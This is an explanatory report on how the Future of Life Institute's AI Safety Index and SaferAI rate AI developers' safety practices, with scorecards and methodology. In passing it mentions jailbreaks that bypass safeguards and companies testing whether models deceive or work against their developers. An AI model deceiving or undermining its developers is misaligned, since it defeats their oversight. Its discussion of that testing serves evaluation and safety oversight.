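# Safety ratings of AI companies as evidence that known safety measures go unused

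## What the ratings are and what question they are asked to answer

AI safety ratings are scores that outside groups give to developers of advanced AI systems for how they handle the dangers of those systems. The two main ratings come from nonprofits. The Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts gives companies letter grades. SaferAI, a French organization, publishes percentage scores for companies' risk management.

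The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) graded nine developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, and the French company Mistral. All nine build large general-purpose models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. On a scale where 4.3 is an A+ and 0 is an F, Anthropic came first with 2.66 and Mistral last with 0.33. The top and bottom scores are more than two full letter grades apart, even though the companies work on similar technology and can read one another's published safety policies.

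One explanation for the ratings is that effective safety measures exist and the lowest-rated companies do not use them. If so, copying the highest-rated companies would remove a good deal of risk. But the same ratings could also result if the lowest-rated companies merely published less, or if no company, including the one rated C+, had methods that work.

The Future of Life Institute wants its ratings to make safety practices visible and comparable, so that companies feel pressure on their reputations, and to help the public tell real measures from empty commitments. Siméon Campos, who founded SaferAI, told TIME in 2024 that his ratings fill a gap while governments make no assessments of their own. Neither organization designed its ratings to test whether known safety measures go unused, and the scores are evidence about that only under some extra assumptions.

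### Adoption gap and knowledge gap

An adoption gap is a shortfall in safety that exists because developers do not use known and available measures, while a knowledge gap exists because nobody yet has an adequate method. The terms describe the source of a shortfall and do not imply that anyone is negligent or that the missing measure would be cheap.

The difference matters because the two problems need different remedies. On a hospital ward, some patients get infections because staff skip washing their hands. The staff know how to wash them and have soap, so the remedy is enforcement through rules, spot checks and penalties. Other patients have infections that no existing antibiotic can treat. Enforcement won't cure them, because they need a new drug, and developing one takes research. A hospital that confuses the two problems will spend money on the wrong remedy.

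AI development has plausible cases of each. The Future of Life Institute recommended in July 2026 that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek set up and publicise a whistleblower policy, meaning a protected way for employees to report safety concerns. Writing such a policy requires no new discovery. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards, are a different sort of problem. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) listed the difficulty of preventing them among the reasons it could be hard to keep risks low once models become dangerous enough.

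Many cases are mixed. For example, a company may skip an existing test that would catch only part of a danger. The part the test would have caught belongs to the adoption gap, and the rest belongs to the knowledge gap.

### Frameworks, model cards and pause commitments

Raters work largely from two kinds of document. One is the safety framework, a company's published policy on how it identifies, assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. The research group METR introduced the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the first such policy to September 2023 and counts twelve by December 2025.

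Most frameworks follow an if-then pattern. The company names a dangerous ability, sets a threshold for it, and tests how close its models come. When a model reaches the threshold, the company must have certain safeguards in place. The two main kinds are security to stop thieves from copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and measures to stop users from misusing it. In the version of OpenAI's framework that METR excerpted, for example, a model reached the "High" threshold in biology if it gave meaningful help to a novice who wanted to create a known biological threat. OpenAI then had to have safeguards ready before release. At the next threshold, "Critical", it needed them while the model was still in development.

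A model card, also called a system card, is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, abilities and limits. A rater who has both the card and the company's framework can at least compare what the company intends to do for all its top models with what it says it did for one of them.

The pause commitment, a pledge to stop developing or deploying a model if it reaches a danger threshold without adequate safeguards, would burden a company more than any other part of its framework. Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared, nine contained conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Only six had both, and Cohere's had neither. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided their pause commitments by July 2026.

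Frameworks began as voluntary documents, but some laws now make use of them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a SaferAI paper by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), describes two. Developers of the most capable models can show compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which commits them to giving the EU's AI Office a framework. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, although what counts as a violation remains unclear.

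### What companies promised in Seoul

Many of these frameworks stem from voluntary commitments that sixteen companies made around an AI summit in Seoul. The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments on 21 May 2024, and AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an archived copy of the text. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France. In it, the company would set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, explain how it would keep risks below them, and state what it would do if a model crossed one.

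Under the pause commitment in Paragraph IV, the companies agree that, "in the extreme", they will not develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. They also promise, among other things, to attack their own models in search of flaws, protect the weights of unreleased models, reward outsiders who report problems, and publish their models' capabilities and limitations, which is roughly what a model card does.

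The text gives the companies a lot of discretion. They set the thresholds themselves, with input from governments "as appropriate". They may change their approach later if they publicly explain why, and they may withhold details if publishing them would increase the risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. A company could therefore comply while publishing little that an outside reader could grade.

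Some signatories did not publish a framework. METR's December 2025 list includes ten of the sixteen original signatories and omits IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, now called Z.ai. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Z.ai to publish a full framework. Writing one requires no scientific breakthrough, and other companies had shown how to do it. Both companies had promised this known step and had not completed it two years later. It is harder to tell how much the document would have changed inside either company.

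### The ratings from 2023 to 2026

Outside groups began to compare companies in 2023, before most of the frameworks existed. The main efforts since then are these:

- Autumn 2023: Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, scored six companies against 42 practices, from 82% down to 48%.
- October 2023, with later editions in 2024 and 2025: Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scored how much companies disclose; the averages, in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), were 37, 58 and 40.
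- October 2024: SaferAI published its first ratings, of six companies, from 0 to 2.2 out of 5, as Chow reported in *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says* (2024).
- December 2024: the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), the first edition, graded six companies.
- July 2025: the second edition of the AI Safety Index came out.
- July 2025: SaferAI issued new ratings, this time of published frameworks on 65 criteria, an event covered in Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025).
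- September 2025: Zach Stein-Perlman made the latest update to AI Lab Watch, his comparison of how companies work to avert catastrophe.
- Late 2025: Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks for SaferAI, from 34% down to 8%.
- December 2025: the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the third edition, assessed eight companies.
- July 2026: the fourth edition of the AI Safety Index graded nine companies, and SaferAI updated its own ratings.

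Numbers from different lines of this list are not comparable because the raters used different standards. Anthropic had the top score in both the 2023 review (82%) and SaferAI's late-2025 ratings (34%). The 2023 reviewers gave points where a company's policy matched a list of practices from the British government, while SaferAI measured companies' frameworks against what it would expect of an industry like aviation or nuclear power.

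### From published text to practice to risk

Raters cannot watch a company at work, so they rely mostly on published text. Getting from a score to a claim about safety therefore requires inferring the company's actual practice from that text, and then inferring how the practice affects risk.

Suppose a company writes in its safety framework that before every release it will test whether the new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. A rater can give credit for that written commitment right away. To rate the company's practice, the rater also needs to know whether staff tested the version that customers received, whether they tried hard enough to bring out what the model can do, and whether a bad result ever delayed a launch. Even a company that did all of this may have reduced the risk very little, because the tests may have missed the dangerous ability or the safeguards may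 be easy to jailbreak.

What a company publishes can overstate or understate what it does in practice. The Future of Life Institute concedes that companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor safety work. For example, its index leaves out how much companies spend on protecting model weights against theft because they rarely disclose it, even though the practice is critical. The institute also cannot check individual claims and has to assume that official reports are true.

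It is hard to tell how much a company's safety practices reduce risk, because there is no long record of averted and unaverted AI catastrophes to show which measures work. People in aviation and nuclear power learned much of what they know about safety from accidents. Stelling and colleagues point out that some potential harms from AI could be irreversible or global, which would rule out learning from accidents, and that AI's abilities may advance faster than safeguards. A rater who gives credit for a measure therefore relies on analogy with other industries or on expert judgment.

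The two main ratings rely on different evidence. Since 2025, SaferAI has scored only the text of companies' safety frameworks. The AI Safety Index also draws on model cards, test results from outside researchers, press reports of incidents, and a questionnaire that five of the nine companies answered for the July 2026 edition. These sources give its reviewers some information about what companies do in practice, though much of it still comes from the companies themselves.

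### Three readings of the spread

People who look at the distance between 2.66 and 0.33 can take it in three ways, and they part company over the two steps.

On the adoption reading, the spread in ratings shows an adoption gap, meaning that lower-rated companies don't use safety measures that the leaders already use. This reading assumes that companies that publish more safety measures also carry out more of them, that those measures lower the risk, and that the other companies could adopt what the leaders do. If all three assumptions hold, Mistral or DeepSeek could raise its grade to a C+ without any new discovery and would be safer for it, and a regulator could speed this up.

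People who hold the documentation reading doubt that published text shows what companies do in practice, and they think the scores mostly record what companies choose to publish. A low score is then a sign that a company has published little, though it may be doing careful safety work privately or none at all. A rule requiring every company to publish a framework might raise the lowest grades without changing anything else.

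Those who favour the knowledge reading can grant that the leaders do what they publish. They question the inference from a company's practices to its level of risk, because in their view even the best companies lack adequate methods. They point to the gap between the top score and a perfect one. Anthropic was 2.33 points ahead of Mistral but 1.64 points short of an A+. The second figure is some evidence for their view, because the Future of Life Institute asked its reviewers to grade against absolute standards rather than rank the companies against each other. If the knowledge reading is right, a low-scoring company that copied the leader in every respect would still be unsafe.

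The readings are compatible, since one may be right about whistleblower policies and another about the control of systems more capable than people. *AI Safety Index Winter 2025*, the institute's December 2025 edition, combines them. It attributes the largest gaps between companies to limited disclosure, weak evidence of systematic safety processes, and uneven adoption of robust evaluation practices. Limited disclosure fits the documentation reading, uneven adoption fits the adoption reading, and weak evidence could fit either.

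## How the AI Safety Index grades companies

For the July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, seven reviewers read files of evidence on nine companies. They gave each company a letter grade in each of six domains, or groups of indicators. A company's overall grade is the average of the six.

### From evidence to a grade

The Future of Life Institute first chose which companies to grade. It considered whether each had a model near the top of Arena, a leaderboard of AI models, on 11 April 2026, and whether it was still investing in new ones. The institute also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time, but the institute kept it for one more edition because the company was still investing heavily in research.

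Staff then gathered evidence on 37 indicators. An indicator is one item that reviewers consider, such as whether a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its models. The six domains are:

- Risk Assessment (6 indicators): how the company tests its main model for dangerous abilities
- Current Harms (9): how its models do on safety tests, and what harm people have linked to them
- Safety Frameworks (4): the quality of its published framework
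- Existential Safety (4): its plans and research for AI that could match or exceed human abilities
- Governance and Accountability (4): its legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers
- Information Sharing (10): its openness about models and risks, and its stance on regulation

The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. Most of the evidence was public, but in April the institute had also emailed the companies a survey of 35 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing policies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it.

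The evidence on one company can come from several models. For xAI, the institute used the model card for Grok 4.1 and the safety-test scores for Grok 4.3. Each grade therefore applies to the company as a whole.

Reviewers received the evidence in grading sheets with the same rows for every company. The sheets also summarise relevant laws in China, the EU and some American states. The institute meant these summaries as background, but in one row, on watermarking (marking AI-made content so that people can recognise it), Chinese law takes the place of evidence about the companies. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba each get a "yes" there because a 2025 national standard requires companies to label such content and the government enforces it.

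The reviewers are unpaid. They include machine-learning professors such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley and David Krueger of Montreal, and governance specialists such as Robert Trager of Oxford. Reviewers graded only the domains that matched their expertise, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

Each reviewer gives a company one letter grade per domain, not one per indicator. The indicators have no fixed weights, so one reviewer may give the most weight to outside testing and another to the range of dangers a company tests for. The institute converts the letters to numbers, averages them across reviewers to get a score for each domain, and then averages the six domain scores.

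Each domain therefore makes up a sixth of the overall score, however many indicators it has. If reviewers weighted indicators equally within each domain, each of the four indicators in Safety Frameworks would make up about 4% of the overall score, and each of the ten in Information Sharing would make up less than 2%.

A single reviewer can also change the result slightly. If five reviewers grade a domain and one of them raises a company's grade from C to B, the domain score rises by 0.2 and the overall score by about 0.03.

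### The July 2026 scorecard

These are the grades:

| Company | Overall | Score | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
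| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The institute appears to round grades down. A C+ starts at 2.3 and a B- at 2.7, so Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+ and OpenAI's 2.28 is a C. Elsewhere in its report the institute gives OpenAI a C+, probably by mistake, since a C fits the score and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also lists a C. The institute's report also gives the highest Existential Safety grade as C-, while the scorecard shows nothing above a D+.

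Because the letter grades are rounded, the numerical scores are a better guide. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02, a smaller difference than one reviewer's change of mind could make. Three companies score above 2, Meta scores 1.32, and the other five score below 0.9. The largest gap between adjacent companies is the 0.69 between Google DeepMind and Meta.

The gap between Anthropic and Mistral is widest in Governance, where Anthropic has a B and Mistral an F, and narrowest in Existential Safety, where six companies failed and the highest grade was a D+.

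Grades in the Safety Frameworks domain reflect more than the framework documents. Four companies have no framework. DeepSeek and Mistral got an F for this, but Z.ai and Alibaba got a D- because reviewers gave some credit for dedicated safety teams and for signing general safety commitments. The institute took the domain's four indicators from SaferAI, which also supplied evidence. The reviewers did their own scoring, but their grades in this domain are not fully independent of SaferAI's ratings.

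### What the 37 indicators observe

A company can do well on an indicator because it has made a promise or because it has described its own work. It can also do well because an outsider tested its model, or because of events on the public record. The institute groups its indicators by subject, which hides how much of the Index comes from each kind of evidence. Sorting them by their definitions gives this:

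| What reviewers look at | Number | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Published policies and pledges | 14 | The four parts of a safety framework; strategy for existential safety; company structure; openness of the whistleblowing policy; quality of the whistleblowing policy; description of how models should behave; EU code of practice; Seoul commitments; October 2025 superintelligence statement; commitments on incident reporting; leaders' statements about extreme risks |
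| Disclosures about practice | 15 | All six Risk Assessment indicators; protection of safeguards from fine-tuning; watermarking; user privacy; monitoring of models used inside the company; safety research; support for outside research; publication of system prompts; reporting to the G7; answers to the institute's survey |
| Test scores of models | 4 | Stanford's HELM Safety and AIR-Bench; TrustLLM; the Center for AI Safety's tests |
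| Recorded events | 4 | Safety incidents and the response to them; military work; record on whistleblowers; lobbying on AI regulation |

(Fine-tuning is extra training that can strip out a model's safeguards, and a system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a company gives its model.)

By this count, 29 of the 37 indicators, or 78%, concern what companies promise or disclose. Some could go in another row. For instance, the indicator on incident reporting covers both a company's commitments and its track record, and the one on military work covers both policies and contracts. Even if a few were moved, most indicators would still concern promises or disclosures.

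Reviewers chose their own weights, so the counts don't show how much each kind of evidence influenced the grades. Of the eight indicators in the last two rows, six are in Current Harms, one is in Governance and one is in Information Sharing. The other three domains, which make up half of the overall score, have none. Risk Assessment does include outside testers' findings, but mostly through the company's own model card.

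Some disclosures require little trust in the company. Anyone can download the weights of DeepSeek's V4, for example, so outsiders can confirm that the company has given up control over what people do with the model. It's much harder for them to confirm that a company monitors the models its own staff use.

The test scores have gaps too. Meta's Muse Spark had no score on any of the four sets of tests, so reviewers had to base Meta's Current Harms grade on the other five indicators.

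Two of the Information Sharing indicators have little to do with how a company handles danger. One is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. The other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. A company could test its models carefully and still oppose such a ban or leave the survey unanswered.

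The survey indicator is easier to justify than the endorsement, because companies that answer give the public facts it would otherwise lack, including unflattering ones. For example, Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no outside safety testing of its model GLM-5 before release, and reviewers gave the company an F in Risk Assessment.

Neither indicator can explain much of the spread in overall scores. With equal weights, going from the worst possible grade to the best on one of them would add about 0.07 to a company's score, while Anthropic's score is 2.33 higher than Mistral's.

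### Risk Assessment in detail

In the Risk Assessment domain, the institute tries hardest to judge what companies do rather than what they promise. Reviewers grade the tests that companies carried out on their main models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta got a D+, xAI got a D-, and the other four companies failed.

The three leaders all published results on four dangers: help with biological or chemical weapons, hacking, automated AI research, and models that deceive or work against their developers. Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts test how well Claude Opus 4.7 could help with known weapons. They found it good at drawing together published research but weak where a task needed a new approach. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the company's threshold for novel weapons but still needed strong safeguards.

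OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on 350 unpublished virology questions and compared its answers on other laboratory tasks with those of PhD scientists. It treated the model as "High" in biology but not "Critical". Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached an early-warning threshold for hacking but not the level its framework treats as critical.

The leaders also described their elicitation, the methods testers use to bring out everything a model can do. They gave models software tools and more computing time. Anthropic also tested versions trained without the usual refusals, and OpenAI gave outside researchers versions that refused less. This matters because a model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still be able to explain it, and somebody who jailbreaks the model could get the answer.

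Some decisions depended as much on judgement as on measurement. For example, when Anthropic decided that Opus 4.7 could not automate its AI research, it relied partly on the opinion of the officer in charge of its framework, who had talked to staff and watched how they used the model.

Companies ranked below the leaders published less evidence. Meta tested Muse Spark for most of the same dangers but not for manipulation, a model's ability to change people's beliefs or behaviour by harmful means. xAI published nothing on automated AI research, and its rewards for outsiders who find flaws don't cover problems with the model's behaviour. Z.ai reported a score on a hacking test, but as a measure of its model's capability rather than of risk. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral published no results on any of these dangers.

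Although the top companies received equal grades in this domain, the institute ranks OpenAI first, and two reviewers praised it for covering the broadest range of risks. But the grading sheet lists no manipulation test for GPT-5.5, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind both reported one. The reviewers may have been more impressed by OpenAI's outside testers, who included the American and British governments' AI institutes and several private groups.

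No company did better partly because of the scale that reviewers used. A C means "partial assessments" with "little external input", and a B means robust assessments with limited external review. An A requires independent review and "no serious harm potential". On a literal reading, a company that tested a dangerous model perfectly could still miss the top grade.

Reviewers found three omissions that nearly every company shared.

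#### No trials with people

A human uplift trial measures how much a model helps people do something dangerous. Some participants work with the model and others without it, and researchers compare how far each group gets. No company reported such a trial for the model the institute graded.

The leading companies have some experience with trials that measure how much AI helps people with biological tasks. Anthropic ran a trial with Claude Opus 4.6, the version before the one graded, in which PhD-level experts tried to work out how to reconstruct a difficult virus. Panoplia Laboratories included Gemini 2.5 Pro in a randomised trial that compared novices using AI in a real laboratory with novices who had only the internet. OpenAI has not mentioned a randomised trial since the GPT-5 model card.

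These trials matter most when a new model is much more capable than the last one, which is also when the old results are least useful. A company might object that the trials are slow and that one model's results roughly predict the next model's. That objection is reasonable if the new model is only slightly more capable.

#### No independent check of the company's own tests

The grading sheet lists all nine companies as "Not Mentioned" on whether an outside expert reviewed their safety tests. Such a reviewer would check whether the company ran its tests properly and drew the right conclusions from them. Letting outsiders test the model is a separate practice, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all do it.

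Even those outside testers have limited independence. OpenAI offers to pay all of them, though some decline. It has the final say over which findings appear in its model card, and testers need its approval to publish results from pre-release testing. Google DeepMind also pays its testers and writes its own summary of what they found. Both companies say payment does not depend on the results.

An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor will check whether a company has met its legal duties on its safety framework, which is narrower than a full review of its tests.

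#### Little testing before staff use the model

Companies often let their own staff use a new model before releasing it to the public. A dangerous model could cause some of its harm during that time. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing GPT-5.5 only after a period of broad use inside the company.

The institute calls OpenAI the only company to disclose this timing. But according to the Meta entry in the institute's own grading sheet, outside tests of Muse Spark were complete before broad internal use. If that entry is right, companies can test first, and the downside is mostly delay. The sheet gives no timing for Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

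All three omissions look more like failures to use known measures than gaps in knowledge, because companies have already taken these measures or could arrange them with existing methods. With a C+, the leaders are a questionable standard for others to copy, since Mistral could match Anthropic in this domain and still lack all three measures. One reviewer also complained more broadly that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and do not explain how they choose which risks to test.

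### Scores across the editions

The Index has grown from six companies in the first edition to nine in the fourth, so a company's rank depends partly on which other companies are included. The Future of Life Institute describes the Index as twice-yearly, but no Winter 2026 edition appears to be out as of early October 2026, and the institute still presents the July edition as current.

The December 2025 and July 2026 editions are fairly easy to compare. They share 35 indicators, and the panel stayed largely the same, with Trager as the new member. The December scores come from the Future of Life Institute's page for that edition:

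| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | -0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | -0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | -0.07 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | -0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | -0.11 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | -0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | -0.55 |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | n/a |

Seven of the eight returning companies lost points. The top three companies' losses are too small to mean much, since a new reviewer or one changed opinion could produce them. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C because its score dropped by 0.03 points. The losses at xAI and DeepSeek are too large to explain that way.

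Most of the decline must have come from something other than the two new indicators, on safety incidents and military work. Both belong to the Current Harms domain, where grades rose for four of the eight companies and fell for only two compared with those in *AI Safety Index Winter 2025*.

Anthropic's total stayed steady, but its grades rose in four domains and fell in two. Its Safety Frameworks grade rose from C+ to B-, even though one reviewer thought the company had damaged frameworks across the industry by weakening its commitment to pause. Its Risk Assessment grade fell from B to C+, as did OpenAI's.

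The two companies' grades could have fallen without any drop in testing. The scale for Risk Assessment also covers how well a company controls serious harms, so the same amount of testing can earn a lower grade when the models are more dangerous. Reviewers may also have become stricter. The published grades are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

xAI's decline is hard to interpret for another reason. Five companies answered the December survey, as Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, announced for the institute. xAI had taken part then, but it sent no answers for the July 2026 edition, and its Information Sharing grade went from C to D. Some of that drop may reflect the missing survey itself, and some may reflect what the company did in public.

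For the companies that publish least, a grade can also depend on how reviewers treat missing information. In the Governance domain, some reviewers found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. DeepSeek and Z.ai both fell from a D to an F in that domain. Either company could have received the lower grade without changing its practices, if more reviewers in 2026 counted missing evidence against it.

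## How SaferAI scores published safety frameworks

SaferAI now looks only at the text of a company's safety framework, while reviewers for the AI Safety Index look at many kinds of evidence. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria and combined the results into a percentage for each company. They published their study in December 2025 and later revised it.

All twelve companies promised a framework under the Seoul commitments and then published one. Five of them also appear in the Index: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The others are Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, the Emirati company G42 and the South Korean company Naver.

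SaferAI scores only companies that have published a safety framework, so its table leaves out Mistral and Z.ai, and even the lowest-scoring company in it has published one.

### The criteria and where they come from

SaferAI sorts its criteria into four dimensions:

- Risk identification (9 criteria): which dangers the company looks for, whether it searches for unknown ones, and whether it works out how each could lead to harm
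- Risk analysis and evaluation (15): how much risk the company will accept, and which thresholds tell it that it is getting close
- Risk treatment (21): security, safeguards against misuse, measures against losing control of a model, and checks that all of these still work
- Risk governance (20): who makes decisions, who can challenge them, and who checks that staff follow the framework

Each dimension makes up a quarter of the overall score. A criterion in risk identification therefore counts, on average, more than twice as much as one in risk treatment.

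The published weights also vary within each dimension. Explaining why the framework leaves out certain risks is worth 5% of the overall score, the pause commitment about 3%, and a promise to let outside testers write their reports without interference about 0.2%. The authors set these weights by their own judgement of what matters. Someone who put more trust in outside testing would give that promise more weight, but the ranking would stay the same because all twelve companies scored 0% on it.

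The criteria come from a 2025 paper by Campos and colleagues, who took risk management practices from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance and adapted them to AI. Three of them also worked on the scoring study.

Under this approach, a company first sets a risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept. The study's glossary gives the example of a less than 1% chance of more than $500 million in economic damage per year. The company then chooses two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator measures how dangerous a model has become, such as its score on a hacking test. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work, such as the share of jailbreaks that succeed. If a model crosses a risk threshold, its safeguards must reach a matching control threshold. Existing frameworks have this if-then pattern, but SaferAI also wants measurable thresholds and an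 argument that they keep the risk within the tolerance.

Stelling and colleagues call this yardstick aspirational and do not claim that AI companies could meet it today. They chose it because regulators, investors and the public may want the same assurance from an AI company that they get from an airline or a nuclear operator.

SaferAI scores companies against an ideal borrowed from other industries, which guarantees fairly low scores. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would still get only a little over half the marks. Anthropic's 34% is its share of the available marks and doesn't directly measure how much risk remains. The ideal may also need to change, since SaferAI accepts that managing AI risks well may take approaches that don't exist yet.

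### From a passage of text to a percentage

For each criterion, SaferAI's researchers look for relevant passages in the framework, compare them with a short checklist, and choose one of seven marks:

| Mark | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| 0% | No mention of the subject |
| 10% | A minimal reference with almost no detail |
| 25% | Some evidence of early thinking, with sparse detail |
| 50% | A structured approach with important gaps |
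| 75% | Substantial detail with minor gaps |
| 90% | Comprehensive detail, including unusual cases |
| 100% | The highest possible standard |

SaferAI made the steps smaller at the two ends to separate companies that ignore a subject from those that barely touch on it. In the middle, an undecided researcher has to choose between, say, 25% and 50%.

A company that says it "may consider" a safety measure gets a lower score than one that commits to it. Stelling and colleagues reason that a framework should let outsiders examine a company's plans before a danger arises, which they can't do if every step is optional.

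xAI lost marks this way. In its February 2025 draft, it said what it "would" do, including notifying law enforcement immediately in an emergency. In the August 2025 version it wrote that it "may" do many of these things. It also dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. SaferAI lowered its marks for outside checks, incident response and information sharing.

SaferAI gives flexible commitments fewer marks because outsiders cannot hold a company to them, though it grants that flexibility may be sensible in a young field. Companies can reasonably argue that if nobody knows yet which safeguards will work on a future model, a firm promise to use a particular one could turn out to be a mistake.

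For security and misuse safeguards, SaferAI uses either the mark for outside verification or the combined mark for the company's own description and proof, whichever is higher. This lets a company make up for weak commitments with outside verification. No company in the study gained from the rule, because none scored higher for outside verification than for its own description and proof.

SaferAI gave each of twelve companies 65 marks, 780 in all, and each mark began as one researcher's reading of the company's framework. One researcher scored risk identification, risk analysis and risk treatment, and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained.

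Readers can check that work, however. For every mark, SaferAI publishes the passages it relied on, its reasoning and a suggestion for improvement, more than 100,000 words in all. Someone who disagrees with a mark can change it and recalculate the total. Readers can't do this with the Index, because its reviewers' individual grades are confidential.

### Two criteria worked through

One criterion in risk analysis is risk tolerance. To score well on it, a company must state clearly how much risk it will accept in each area its framework covers. It can describe a scenario instead of giving a number.

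Meta got 75%. For each area, it listed catastrophic outcomes it must "strive to prevent", such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams. Google DeepMind got 10%. It linked its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but did not define those terms. It also said it sets no criteria for acceptable risk from models that might work against their developers, because its thresholds there are only exploratory.

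Amazon was in between, with 25%. It did not state a risk tolerance, but the researchers inferred one from its danger thresholds. One threshold describes a model that gives a non-expert enough extra help to reliably produce and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. SaferAI advised Amazon to state the maximum risk it would accept separately from the thresholds, preferably as a probability and a severity.

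Meta's 75% looks generous, and a stricter grader could have given 50%, because a list of disasters to prevent barely shows how much risk of each one the company would tolerate. SaferAI covers likelihood in two other criteria, which require probabilities or a full calculation of probability times severity. Meta got 10% and 0% on those, and Google DeepMind got 0% on both.

The first criterion is worth 2.3% of the overall score under the published weights, so the 65-point difference between Meta and Google DeepMind on it accounts for about 1.5 points between their totals. Meta finished one point ahead, 21% to 20%. If Google DeepMind had written a list like Meta's and also scored 75%, it would have ranked higher than Meta.

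One risk governance criterion concerns an executive risk officer, a senior manager who makes sure the company follows its risk process but does not own the risks or make the decisions. The role has a long history in industries like banking.

Anthropic got 75% because it has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its framework and approves some decisions to train or release models. Stelling and colleagues note that it's unclear whether this person is meant to make the decisions or to challenge them. OpenAI got 0% because its framework describes no such officer. But on a related criterion, OpenAI got 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, a committee that advises management on risk. Anthropic got 10% on that criterion.

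The two companies may get similar internal advice through different arrangements. SaferAI marks the officer and the committee separately, so a company needs both for full marks. That makes sense if the officer and committee do different jobs, as they would in a large bank, but less sense at a small company where one group could do both jobs.

### The scores

These are the results from the study:

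| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
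| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |

Anthropic and OpenAI are well ahead of the rest, and eight of the twelve companies score 20% or less. No company reaches 50% in any dimension. Anthropic leads OpenAI because of its governance score, although OpenAI scores higher in risk identification and risk analysis.

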